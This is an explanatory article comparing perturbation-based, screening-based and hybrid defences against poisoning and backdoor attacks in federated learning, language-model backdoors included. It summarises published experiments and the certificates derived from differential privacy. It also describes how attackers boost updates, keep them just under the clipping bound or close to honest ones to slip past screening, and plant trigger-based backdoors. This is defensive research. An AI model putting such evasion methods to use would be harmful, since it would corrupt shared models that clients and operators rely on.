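# Perturbation-based, screening-based and hybrid defences in federated learning

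## Federated learning and the attacks a defence must stop

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or organisations who hold it. A central server coordinates the participants, called clients, which may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the server only the resulting change in the model's weights. Researchers at Google proposed the method for phones in 2016. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) lists Google's Gboard keyboard and Apple's voice assistant Siri among the products built on it.

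Clients' data stays more or less private, but every client can directly influence the shared model, and a malicious client can use that influence to corrupt it. Perturbation-based defences limit every client's contribution or add noise to it, while screening-based defences look for suspect contributions and remove or weaken them. Hybrid defences do both. How well a defence works depends a good deal on what the attacker wants and how much the attacker's contributions differ from honest ones.

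### One training round

Training proceeds in rounds. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, set out the standard version:

1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current model, a long vector of weights $w_t$.
2. Each chosen client $k$ trains that model on its own $n_k$ examples, usually for several passes, and arrives at new weights $w_{t+1}^k$.
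3. The client returns the new weights or, equivalently, the difference $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$. This difference is the client's update.
4. The server combines what it has received into a new shared model, and the next round begins.

The rule for combining is the aggregation rule. The plain one is a weighted average, Federated Averaging or FedAvg:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k$$

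Here $S_t$ is the set of clients chosen in round $t$, and $n$ is the total number of examples those clients hold. *How Robust Are Language Models against Backdoors in Federated Learning?* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2025) defines $n$ this way. The two forms are equal because the fractions $n_k/n$ add up to one. A client with 600 of the round's 6,000 examples has a weight of one tenth.

Averaging the weights of separately trained neural networks can produce a bad model. McMahan and colleagues found this when they averaged two digit-recognition models that had started from different random weights. When both models started from the same weights, the average had a lower loss on the full training set than either model. FedAvg relies on this by starting every client in a round from the same $w_t$.

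Letting clients train for many steps before reporting also reduces communication, which is scarce on phones. On a next-word prediction task with over 500,000 simulated clients, 200 of which took part in each round, FedAvg needed 35 rounds to reach the accuracy that took 820 rounds when each client computed a single gradient per round. The security drawback is that the server receives only the result of a long computation, without the steps that produced it.

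### What the server cannot check

The server receives each update as a vector of perhaps millions of numbers, without the data or the training run that produced it. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that existing frameworks did not verify that clients had trained correctly, and that nobody can guarantee that all of a million enrolled phones are honest. Asking clients for their data would defeat the purpose of using federated learning.

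The server in federated learning holds only the clients' updates, which rules out many tools from centralised machine learning. Lyu, Yu and colleagues (2020) note in their survey, *Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning*, that the server cannot use methods that find poisoned examples or clean the training set. Some defences get around this by assuming that the server has a small clean dataset. Others compare the clients' updates with one another and treat the unusual ones as suspect.

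Comparing updates is hard because even honest ones differ. Clients hold different data, since people type different words and photograph different things. Such data is called non-IID, meaning that it is not independent and identically distributed. The data would be IID if all the training examples were shuffled and dealt out to the clients at random. Each client would then hold a fair sample of the whole, and its average loss would equal, in expectation, the loss over everyone's data.

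McMahan and colleagues built an extreme case from images of handwritten digits. They sorted the images by label, cut the sorted list into 200 pieces and gave each of 100 clients two pieces, so most clients had only two digits. A client with only 3s and 8s will pull the weights towards telling those two apart, even if this makes the model worse at recognising the other eight digits. With 20 local passes and batches of ten, the shared model took 18 rounds to reach 99% accuracy on shuffled data and 173 rounds on the two-digit split.

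Non-IID data does not always slow training. When the same researchers treated each speaking role in Shakespeare's plays as a client, the model learned faster than on a shuffled version of the text, taking 41 rounds instead of 192, possibly because a few roles have a great many lines. Non-IID data makes defence difficult because it spreads out the honest updates. A client with rare but genuine data can send an update far from the others, and the server may be unable to distinguish it from an attacker's.

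### Three aims an attacker may have

Untargeted poisoning aims to make the model worse at everything or to prevent training from converging. Researchers often call the clients responsible Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for participants that may behave arbitrarily. As Lyu and colleagues note, one compromised client can move a plain average arbitrarily, because FedAvg does not limit the length of an update. Whoever runs the server can notice the attack by measuring the drop in accuracy.

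A backdoor attack is harder to notice. The attacker wants the model to work normally except on inputs with a chosen feature, the trigger, for which it should produce an output the attacker has chosen. The trigger can be artificial, such as a white square in the corner of an image, or it can occur naturally. Bagdasaryan and colleagues gave the examples of a classifier that labels cars with racing stripes as birds and a keyboard that completes certain sentences with the attacker's word.

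Their 2018 results, on small image and word-prediction models without a dedicated defence, showed that this could take very few clients. One attacker chosen in one round could bring the shared model to 100% accuracy on the backdoor task. In a simulation with 80,000 participants, an attacker could reach 50% accuracy on the backdoor with eight compromised participants, but needed 400 if they could only tamper with training data. A few malicious clients can still defeat newer defences. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) broke 13 published defences with one to four malicious clients out of 20, although they gave their attacker far more knowledge than a real one would probably have.

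Privacy attackers read the updates to learn about the data used to compute them, without altering the model. Lyu and colleagues list what an attacker may infer: whether a particular record was in a client's training set, general properties of the client's data, what a typical member of a class looks like, or the training inputs themselves.

In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) noted that many language models have weights that each correspond to one word and change only if that word occurs in the training text. The non-zero entries of a phone's update therefore reveal which words its owner has recently typed.

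The server is in the best position to recover clients' training inputs, since it receives every update. Lyu and colleagues treated this as something only a server could do, whereas a more recent survey, *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), counts participants as capable of it too. Either way, the server has to inspect updates to catch a poisoner, but clients may want to hide their updates from it.

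### Measuring a backdoor

Two numbers describe the outcome of a backdoor attack. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants. For a classifier, Kim and colleagues count the triggered inputs that receive the attacker's label. For a text generator, they count those for which the model generates the attacker's intended next words. Main-task accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs.

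An ASR is hard to interpret without a baseline. In a sentiment task with two labels, random guessing yields the attacker's label about half the time, so Kim and colleagues counted their subtlest attack on that task as successful only if its ASR stayed above 50%. A low ASR also doesn't show by itself that a defence is useful. Fenaux and colleagues observe that resetting the model to random weights removes every backdoor, but it also erases everything useful the model has learned. A defence has to lower the ASR while keeping main-task accuracy roughly the same.

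### Far and close malicious updates

Attacks with the same aim can send the server very different updates. Li and colleagues describe early poisoning attacks that sent reversed or random values. These attacks did damage, but their updates were inevitably far from the honest ones, so a defence could find and discard them. Later attacks keep their updates within the normal spread of honest ones.

Fenaux and colleagues turned this into a quantity, the deviation of an attack. It is the distance between the average honest update and the average malicious update that one would expect in a given round:

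$$\delta_{\text{dev}} = \left\lVert\, \mathbb{E}\big[\bar{\Delta}_{\text{honest}}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\bar{\Delta}_{\text{malicious}}\big] \,\right\rVert_2$$

The bars denote averages over the honest and the malicious clients, $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, and $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the Euclidean norm. (Fenaux and colleagues write plain $\delta$, which differential privacy uses for something unrelated.) A far attack has a large deviation and a close attack has a small one.

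They argue that far and close malicious updates have different weaknesses. A far update stands out from an honest majority, and capping the length of updates limits its effect. A close update can get past both measures, but it changes the model less, so a little further training on clean data may remove the backdoor. An attacker who knows the defence will look for a deviation small enough to avoid being screened out or capped, but large enough for the backdoor to survive further training.

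How far a malicious update can sit from the honest average without standing out depends on how widely the honest updates scatter. Suppose a model has a million weights and honest updates vary independently by about 0.001 in each weight. A typical honest client is then about 1 away from the honest average, since $0.001 \times \sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} = 1$. A malicious shift of 0.5 is well within that distance. Non-IID data widens the scatter, which makes an attack that stays close to the average harder to detect.

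Backdoors seem particularly hard to defend against in text models. Zhang, Su and Sun found in *Dim-Krum* that they were harder to stop in language models than in image models, because they tend to be weak relative to the honest updates. *Fed-FA* offers a similar explanation, that a trigger phrase may be obvious to anyone reading the poisoned text but barely change the statistics of the weights. Both findings predate the current generation of language models.

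The deviation is a useful but coarse summary. It compares averages, so it does not show whether some honest client lies further out than the attacker. It also merges length and direction, although a malicious update can have an ordinary length and differ only in direction.

The reasoning about outliers also depends on an honest majority among the clients sampled in each round, which is a stricter condition than an honest majority overall. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server samples ten at random each round, at least five of those ten will be malicious in about one round in forty.

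An adaptive attacker knows the defence and shapes its updates to pass it. Studies differ in how much they assume this attacker knows. Any client that takes part in a round receives the current model, so the attacker has it too, but knowledge of the aggregation rule is a further assumption. Fenaux and colleagues assume the most, with a "full-information adversary" that knows the rule, its settings and every honest update in the round before it submits its own.

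They defend this assumption by analogy with cryptography, where designers plan for the strongest attacker so that weaker ones are covered too. A defence that survives such an attacker should survive a realistic one, but a defence that fails might still work in practice, because real attackers can rarely read other clients' updates.

### Differential privacy and secure aggregation

Two techniques from privacy research come up constantly in this field, and they protect against different things.

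Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change what a computation releases. NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025), from the US standards institute, treat it as a way to quantify the risk to individuals whose information appears in a dataset. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ by one record, and let $M$ be a randomised procedure, such as a training run with random noise in it. In the usual definition, which *Context-Aware Differential Privacy for Language Modeling* (2023) writes out, $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $R$ of possible outputs,

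$$\Pr[M(D) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in R] + \delta$$

When $\varepsilon$ is small, the two probabilities are nearly equal, so the output reveals little about whether the record was included. The term $\delta$ is a small allowance for cases where the bound fails.

*An information theorist’s tour of differential privacy* (2025) expresses the guarantee for a given $\varepsilon$ as a lower bound on a guesser's rates of false alarms and missed detections. With $\delta = 0$ and both rates equal, neither can fall below $1/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the guesser is wrong at least 27% of the time. At $\varepsilon = 10$, the bound is under 0.005%, which is hardly a guarantee.

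The natural unit of privacy in federated learning is a whole client, so *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017) defines neighbouring datasets as ones that differ by everything a single user contributed. It calls this user-level privacy, which is a stronger guarantee than protecting one example at a time. The same guarantee is used to defend against poisoning because it limits how much any single client, including a malicious one, can change the trained model. Training usually achieves this by clipping the length of each update and adding noise, which reduces accuracy somewhat.

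Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server compute the sum of the clients' updates without seeing any individual update. It does not limit a client's influence. In the basic scheme of Bonawitz and colleagues, each client first converts its update to whole numbers. Every pair of clients then agrees on a random mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. The masks cancel when the server adds up the masked updates.

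Suppose three clients hold the values 5, 7 and 9, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100. Each pair shares a mask, which the first client adds and the second subtracts. With masks of 30 (first and second clients), 88 (first and third) and 41 (second and third), the clients send 23, 18 and 80. These add up to 121, which wraps around to 21, the true total. Nothing about a client's value can be inferred from the number it sends alone. The full protocol adds a second layer of masks and can recover when up to a third of the phones drop out mid-round. With about a thousand users and a million weights, each user sent 1.73 times as much data as they would have without the protocol.

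The sum can still reveal information, for instance that someone in the group typed a certain word. *DisAgg* (2026) therefore describes combining secure aggregation with differential privacy, so that the sum itself contains noise.

Bonawitz and colleagues analysed a server that might snoop or lie, and assumed that all users follow the protocol honestly. Poisoning breaks that assumption, and the masks then hide the poisoner's update along with everyone else's. A server that sees only the sum has little means of telling which client sent a bad update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues made this point in 2018, and *CQSA* (2026), a proposal for reconciling privacy with defence against poisoning, starts from the same problem.

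## How the two families are defined and why they are separated

In a November 2025 article, Kim and colleagues divide defences into perturbation-based ones, which treat all updates alike, and screening-based ones, which check for suspect updates before aggregation and can remove them, scale them down or clean them. The article applies this division to four well-known defences.

Their perturbation examples are norm clipping and weak differential privacy, which *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) proposed as defences against backdoors. Their screening example is Multi-Krum, which extends Krum by keeping several updates from each round instead of one. The fourth defence, from *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021), screens the updates and then perturbs those that remain.

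| Defence | Family | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | Perturbation | Shortens any update that is longer than a set bound |
| Weak differential privacy | Perturbation | Adds a small amount of random noise to the combined model |
| Multi-Krum | Screening | Averages only the updates that lie closest to their neighbours |
| FLAME | Hybrid | Discards updates that point away from the majority, clips the rest and adds noise |

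Kim and colleagues are not entirely consistent in how they classify FLAME. They list three kinds of defence in their abstract, but their methods section has only two headings, and they describe FLAME, an "integrated hybrid", under screening and count it as a screening defence in their results. They report that screening did better than perturbation, but one of the two screening defences they tested, FLAME, also clips updates and adds noise.

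### One rule for everyone or a weight for each client

Suppose $K$ clients send the updates $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_K$ in a round. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks, treats the aggregation rule as a function of all these updates and defines the plain average by giving every client the same weight, $1/K$. Standard FedAvg weights clients by how many examples they hold, but a malicious client can lie about that number. If ten clients hold 600 examples each and one of them claims 54,600, its weight rises from 10% to 91%.

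With equal weights, a perturbation-based defence replaces the plain average with

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} T(\Delta_k) + Z$$

where $T$ is one function that applies to every client's update and $Z$ is random noise. For norm clipping with a bound $C$, there is no noise and

$$T(\Delta) = \Delta \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert\Delta\rVert_2}\right)$$

Clipping shortens any update longer than $C$ to length $C$ without changing its direction, and leaves shorter updates unchanged. For weak differential privacy, $Z$ is Gaussian noise with a small standard deviation $\sigma$ in each weight. Kim and colleagues' formula contains only this noise, but *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) describes a server that clips updates before adding noise.

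A screening-based defence gives each client its own weight:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k(\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_K)\, \Delta_k$$

The weight $a_k$ depends on everyone's updates. In Multi-Krum, the server assumes that at most $f$ clients are malicious. It finds the $K - f - 2$ updates nearest to $\Delta_k$ and adds up their squared distances from it. The $m$ clients with the lowest totals each get a weight of $1/m$, and the others get zero. With $m = 1$ this is Krum, and with $m = K$ it is the plain average. (A defence that repairs suspect updates would also have to replace $\Delta_k$ with a repaired version.)

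Clipping can also be written as a weighting, since it multiplies any update longer than the bound by a number below one. That number depends only on the bound and the length of the client's own update, so if the bound is fixed in advance, other clients don't affect the result. In Multi-Krum, a change in other clients' updates can cause a client's update to be excluded.

A small example illustrates both rules. Five clients each send an update that is a single number, so its length is its absolute value. The clipping bound is 1.5, and Multi-Krum is configured for one malicious client and keeps four updates. In round A, the honest clients send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, and the attacker sends 9. In round B, the honest clients send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and −1.0, and the attacker sends 1.3. The −1.0 comes from an honest client with unusual data.

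| Combined update | Round A | Round B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the honest clients only | 1.05 | 0.475 |
| Plain average | 2.64 | 0.64 |
| Norm clipping | 1.14 | 0.64 |
| Multi-Krum | 1.05 | 1.05 |

In round A, Multi-Krum discards the attacker and recovers the honest average exactly, while clipping leaves a small error. In round B, Multi-Krum discards the honest client with unusual data and keeps the attacker, so the result is further from the honest average than it would be with no defence. Clipping changes nothing in round B because no update exceeds the bound.

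### What follows from the difference

Perturbation requires the server to see less of the clients' updates than screening does. The server can add noise using only the combined update. Clipping requires measuring the length of each update, but this can be done one update at a time. Clients can clip their own updates before sending them, which is how *SDBA* (2024), a paper on a durable backdoor attack, describes the method. But a malicious client has no reason to comply, so the server still needs a way to enforce the limit on length.

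Multi-Krum needs the distance between every pair of updates, which is 45 distances for ten clients and 499,500 for a thousand. Secure aggregation hides individual updates, so the server cannot compute these distances. Nguyen and colleagues propose a cryptographic way to screen updates without revealing them, but it would require more computation.

Screening can also exclude an honest client by mistake. Multi-Krum discards $K - m$ updates in every round, even if all the clients are honest. With non-IID data, the discarded clients may well be the ones whose data would most improve the model. Rodríguez-Barroso, Jiménez López and colleagues (2022) point out in *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* that a server loses information when it filters out more clients than necessary. In conference slides, Dmitrienko (2023) lists as an advantage of "detection and filtering" that it doesn't reduce accuracy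 on the main task, but that advantage depends on discarding mostly malicious updates.

Norm clipping never excludes a client, but it shortens an honest update that exceeds the bound. Noise affects the whole model, including honest clients' contributions. Perturbation therefore spreads its harm across all clients, whereas a screening mistake harms only particular clients, possibly the same ones round after round.

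What happens to a malicious contribution differs as well. A weight of zero removes it completely, but clipping only bounds it. If $f$ of the $K$ clients are malicious and every update has length at most $C$, together they can shift the average by at most

$$\frac{f\,C}{K}$$

With one malicious client in ten and a bound of 1, the attacker can contribute at most 0.1 per round. This limit applies to each round separately, so an attacker who takes part in 20 rounds and always pushes in the same direction could contribute up to 2 in total, although honest clients' updates may counteract this in the meantime.

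Screening sets no such limit on the updates it accepts. A malicious update that passes Multi-Krum keeps its full length and gets more weight in the average, because the server averages fewer updates. If Multi-Krum keeps eight of ten updates, each has a weight of one eighth instead of one tenth. In practice, only the spread of the honest updates limits how far a malicious update can move the model.

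Nguyen and colleagues had already divided backdoor defences along much the same line in 2021, and gave a further reason for doing so. Their categories were defences based on anomaly detection and defences inspired by differential privacy, which use clipping and noise. They argued that anomaly detection relies on detailed assumptions about the attacker's strategy or the clients' data, and may fail if those assumptions are wrong. Clipping and noise don't need such assumptions, but enough noise to remove a backdoor also damages the honest part of the model. This difference is a good reason to keep the families apart, because a server operator who knows little about the likely attack has more reason to use noise than one who can describe what a malicious update would look like.

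Nguyen and colleagues probably overstate how general clipping and noise are. Someone has to choose the clipping bound and the noise level, and suitable values depend on how long honest updates usually are and how strong the attack is. They themselves criticise earlier work for finding the noise level by trial and error, which is hard for a server with no training data to test on.

### How "perturbation" changed its meaning

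Earlier surveys use "perturbation" differently. In Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues' survey, perturbation methods are defences that clients use against privacy attacks. Clients add noise to, or otherwise alter, the parameters they share or the data they train on, so that an attacker can learn less from them. For example, gradient compression drops the small entries of a gradient before the client sends it. Another method alters a client's training data while keeping the features that the model needs. The survey puts differential privacy in a separate category.

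*A Survey of Trustworthy Federated Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) uses "perturbation" in a similar way. Its main table has separate rows for security, privacy and robustness. The privacy row lists "perturbation-based" methods next to methods based on differential privacy. The robustness row, which covers poisoning and backdoors, lists robust aggregation, Byzantine detection and hybrid mechanisms. *A Survey of What to Share in Federated Learning* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2023) likewise mentions gradient perturbation as a way to strengthen a privacy guarantee.

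The defences that Kim and colleagues sort into two families therefore sat under quite different headings in these surveys:

| | Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | Robust aggregation | Hybrid mechanism, together with noise | Perturbation |
| Weak differential privacy | Server defence based on differential privacy | Hybrid mechanism, together with clipping | Perturbation |
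| Krum or Multi-Krum | Robust aggregation | Robust aggregation | Screening |
| Meaning of "perturbation" | Client defence against privacy attacks | Privacy defence | Uniform treatment of updates against backdoors |

Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues put norm clipping and Krum in the same class because both replace the plain average with something less sensitive to extreme values. Kim and colleagues separate them because only Krum decides which clients to keep. Definitions of "hybrid" also differ. Zhang and colleagues define it as a combination of robust aggregation and Byzantine detection, and they classify Sun and colleagues' clipping and noise as hybrid, although neither operation detects Byzantine clients. Kim and colleagues use clipping and noise as their standard example of perturbation alone.

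The new use of "perturbation" makes sense because the same operations can protect both privacy and the model. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues concluded that defences designed for privacy, particularly those based on differential privacy, also give partial protection against attacks on the model, but that the reverse doesn't hold. *Venomancer* (2024), a paper on a backdoor attack, described weak differential privacy as "perturbing" updates with Gaussian noise to stop backdoors rather than to protect privacy. However, it listed norm clipping as a separate type of defence and had no perturbation family. Kim and colleagues grouped clipping and noise together as perturbation.

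The change matters when comparing results across these papers. An older survey may call a perturbation method successful because an attacker learned little about the clients' data, but that doesn't show how the method affects a backdoor's ASR. Conversely, a perturbation defence in Kim and colleagues' sense may give no useful privacy. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* points out that with norm clipping alone, clients' updates still reach the server unprotected, and that weak differential privacy adds too little noise for a meaningful guarantee.

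Screening has been classified more consistently, though under other names. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues list anomaly detection as a server defence against poisoning, and Zhang and colleagues' Byzantine detection serves the same purpose. One exception is *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which counts both noise perturbation and anomaly detection as defences against membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. One likely reason is that attackers can poison a model to make it leak more about its training data, so detecting the poisoned update also protects privacy.

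### How common the wording is

Software can make a similar distinction for practical reasons. The documentation for FLTest, a testing library, separates "client-side perturbation" from "robust aggregation". According to SEED-VT's *Defenses (PPFL techniques)*, the library clips each client's update and adds noise to it as soon as that client finishes training. It applies Krum, the median and the trimmed mean just before aggregation, when all the updates are available. The trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values of each weight and averages the rest.

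The same documentation includes a small example in which two of six clients plant a strong backdoor. Without a defence, the ASR is 80%. Clipping with a bound of 0.5 reduces it to 67%, and taking the median of each weight reduces it to 3%. The example covers only one attack and one clipping bound, so it is weak evidence about which approach is better in general, but it shows that a bounded contribution can still be large enough for a backdoor to work.

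The distinction is fairly common, but the two labels appear to be rare as a pair. Kim and colleagues cite no earlier work for them, and a web search found only their article using both. *SDBA* discusses the same four defences one by one. *Structure-Aware Distributed Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2026), published a few months after Kim and colleagues' article, divides the field into robust aggregation and detection-based defences, and puts Krum in the first group.

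## The case for limiting every update alike

A malicious client among 30 normally supplies only a thirtieth of the average, and the other 29 largely drown it out. Early backdoor attacks got around this by boosting the update. Suppose the attacker has trained a backdoored model $w^*$ and all $K$ clients in the round have equal weight. It sends $K(w^* - w_t)$, and the average then cancels the factor $K$:

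$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{K}\,K(w^* - w_t) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{\text{honest}} \Delta_k = w^* + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{\text{honest}} \Delta_k$$

Late in training the honest updates are small, so the shared model lands close to $w^*$ after a single round.

The attack depends on sending a very long update, so clipping limits its effect. If the server clips every update to a maximum length of $C$, $f$ malicious clients out of $K$ can shift the average by at most $fC/K$, because their combined contribution can't be longer than the sum of their individual lengths. For example, with 30 clients and a backdoored model at a distance of 2 from the current one, a boosted update has length 60. Clipping it to length 3 means it moves the average by only 0.1, or 5% of the way to the backdoored model.

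This limit doesn't depend on the honest updates, however varied they are, and the server needs neither an honest majority nor an estimate of $f$. If half the clients are malicious, their influence is large but still limited to $C/2$. The server also doesn't try to identify malicious clients, so updates from clients with rare but genuine data still count.

### The first experiments with clipping

Sun and colleagues tested clipping in 2019 on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with roughly 100 images each, so the data was naturally non-IID. The server picked 30 clients per round to train a small image classifier. The attacker wanted the model to classify 7s as 1s only when certain people had written them.

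An attacker who knows the bound will stay below it, so the researchers assumed this knowledge and studied clipping rather than having the server discard updates that exceeded the bound. Their attacker trained on the backdoor for a while, pulled the result back to within an allowed distance of the current model, and repeated this several times before boosting the update.

With one attacker in every round, the tested bounds of 3, 5 and 10 let the attacker move the average by 0.1, 0.17 and 0.33 respectively. The bound of 3 stopped the attack with almost no effect on main-task accuracy. The effect was small because 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2 in most rounds, so the bound rarely changed them.

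Even without a defence, the backdoor worked noticeably less well when fewer than 1% of users were malicious. An attacker in every round corresponds to about 3.3% of all users being malicious, and an attacker in every tenth round corresponds to 0.33%.

Honest clients in the experiment could hold correctly labelled 7s from the targeted writers, which helped the defender because ordinary training kept repairing the damage. Sun and colleagues allowed this deliberately, because earlier work had assumed that honest clients had no such examples. It is reasonable to assume that honest clients have correct examples of common inputs, but an attacker can choose a trigger that they almost never see.

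They gave no method for choosing the bound. One option is the median length of the round's updates. This bound adapts as updates shrink during training, but it shortens about half of them every round, and attackers can influence it slightly.

### Weak noise and calibrated noise

Noise can help when the bound is too loose. In the same experiments, a bound of 5 didn't stop the attack by itself, but adding Gaussian noise to each weight weakened it further without hurting overall performance much. The noise level was 0.025. (Their text calls this the variance and their plot labels it $\sigma$, which usually means the standard deviation. Anyone repeating the experiment should know that a variance of 0.025 would mean a standard deviation of 0.16.)

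In weak differential privacy, the server tries several noise levels and keeps one that weakens the attack with an acceptable loss of accuracy. With calibrated noise, the server first chooses $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ for the whole training run and then calculates how much noise they require.

Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, use the standard rule for the calibrated version. In the notation used so far, it is

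$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{K}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K} T(\Delta_k) + \mathcal{N}(0, z^2C^2 I)\right)$$

The last term is independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $zC$ in each weight. Adding or removing one client changes the sum by at most $C$, so the multiplier $z$ is the ratio of the noise's standard deviation to the largest change one client can make. Without clipping, one client could change the sum by any amount, and no finite amount of noise could give the guarantee.

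The server then has to track the total privacy loss across all rounds, a step that weak differential privacy skips. The simplest method adds up the losses from each round, so 300 rounds at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ each give a total of 30. Better methods give a much smaller total, partly because a client reveals nothing in a round for which the server didn't select it.

### What calibrated noise did to backdoors

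In 2018, Bagdasaryan and colleagues concluded that client-level differential privacy didn't suit federated learning as a defence. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro disagreed and tested it against backdoors. In their central version, the server clips and adds noise, as in the rule above. In their local version, each client adds noise while it trains, and the guarantee covers single records instead of whole clients.

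They repeated Sun and colleagues' digit experiment with 2,400 clients and added three other tasks: image classification on CIFAR-10, next-word prediction on Reddit comments and sentiment classification of tweets. One attacker took part in every round for 300 rounds. The table shows the attack success rate for each defence and, in the last column, how much the central version reduced main-task accuracy.

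| Task | No defence | Clipping | Weak DP | Central DP | Accuracy, no defence → central DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 88% | 37% | 16% | 6% ($\varepsilon=3$) | 92% → 78% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 26% | 14% | 8% ($\varepsilon=2.8$) | 84% → 78% |
| Reddit, three triggers | 78–83% | 60–70% | 55–60% | 39–50% ($\varepsilon=1.2$) | 20% → 16% |
| Tweets | 95% | 43% | 35% | 15% ($\varepsilon=2.2$) | 80% → 55% |

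Naseri and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that real differential privacy defends better than clipping or weak noise. The 37% ASR for clipping on digits comes from a bound of 5. With a bound of 3, clipping alone reduced the ASR to 7% and kept accuracy at around 90%. Central differential privacy lowered the ASR by only one more percentage point, and accuracy was about twelve points lower. A looser guarantee of $\varepsilon = 8$ gave an ASR of 38% and an accuracy of 83%, both worse than clipping at 5.

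The results on text are weaker still. Tweets are either positive or negative in this task, so a model with 55% accuracy is barely better than random guessing. On Reddit, the backdoor still worked 39% to 50% of the time under the strongest setting tested there. These models were small recurrent networks, but clipping and noise do no better in more recent comparisons on language models.

Naseri and colleagues also increased the number of attackers. In a test on the digit task, 50 of 100 clients were malicious and all 100 took part in every round. The ASR was about 98% without a defence. Clipping reduced the ASR to 47% and accuracy from 96% to 91%. Adding weak noise lowered the ASR to 42% and accuracy to 84%. An ASR of 47% is still high, but the defence weakened gradually as attackers were added, which is consistent with the bound $fC/K$.

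### From a privacy guarantee to a certificate

These results all concern particular attacks, and a better attack might do more damage. Calibrated noise, unlike weak noise, can yield a certificate, which is a proof that a given prediction would stay the same whatever a limited number of malicious clients did.

Xie and colleagues derive one from differential privacy. Training involves random noise and random client selection, so two runs on the same data produce different models. For a given input and training without an attack, let $F_A$ be the expected confidence over such runs in the most likely class, A, and let $F_B$ be the same for the runner-up, B. With an attack, these values become $F'_A$ and $F'_B$.

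1. The server clips every update and adds the noise itself. The client-level guarantee therefore holds whatever a malicious client sends.
2. Differential privacy carries over to anything computed from the model, including its confidence in a class. With one malicious client, this gives

$$F'_A \ge e^{-\varepsilon}(F_A - \delta), \qquad F'_B \le e^{\varepsilon}F_B + \delta$$

3. The attacker can't promote B above A if the lowest possible $F'_A$ is higher than the highest possible $F'_B$. (Every other class starts no higher than B, so the same limit covers it.) Rearranging gives the condition

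$$F_A > e^{2\varepsilon}F_B + (1 + e^{\varepsilon})\delta$$

4. For $k$ malicious clients, the guarantee weakens from $\varepsilon$ to $k\varepsilon$, and $\delta$ grows as well. Solving the resulting condition for $k$ shows that the prediction is safe as long as

$$k < \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\ln\frac{F_A(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\delta}{F_B(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\delta}$$

Their experiments include the settings $\varepsilon = 0.63$ and $\delta = 0.0029$. With these settings and two possible classes, expected confidences of 0.9 and 0.1 make the right-hand side 1.7, so the prediction is safe against one malicious client. Confidences of 0.99 and 0.01 make it 3.4, so the prediction is safe against three. Even complete certainty raises it only to 4.5, so in this case the bound can guarantee safety against at most four.

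Xie and colleagues trained a model to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart, using 200 clients, 20 of which took part in each round. At $\varepsilon = 0.63$, the model was 97% accurate without an attack, and they could certify some of its predictions against about four malicious clients, or 2% of the total.

More noise doesn't always help. A smaller $\varepsilon$ raises the number of attackers the certificate covers for given confidences, but it also lowers the model's confidence and narrows the gap between $F_A$ and $F_B$. The best $\varepsilon$ was about 0.15 for telling aeroplanes from birds and 0.22 for sentiment in tweets. The certificate covered fewer attackers when the clients' data differed more, because the model was less accurate to begin with. Clipping doesn't need honest clients to resemble one another, but the certificate works better when they do.

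The same paper has a second certificate, which limits how far an attacker can reduce the loss on its backdoor task. Ignoring $\delta$, dividing that loss by $\tau$ requires at least $\ln(\tau)/\varepsilon$ malicious clients, so halving it at $\varepsilon = 0.63$ requires at least two. This limit always gets stronger as $\varepsilon$ falls, because it is set relative to the attacker's loss on the clean model.

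A certificate covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, which no experiment can do. But these certificates have some serious practical limits:

- The first one concerns the average prediction over many training runs. Xie and colleagues estimated it by training 1,000 models, and each run uses up more of the privacy budget. An operator who trains one model gets a much less certain estimate.
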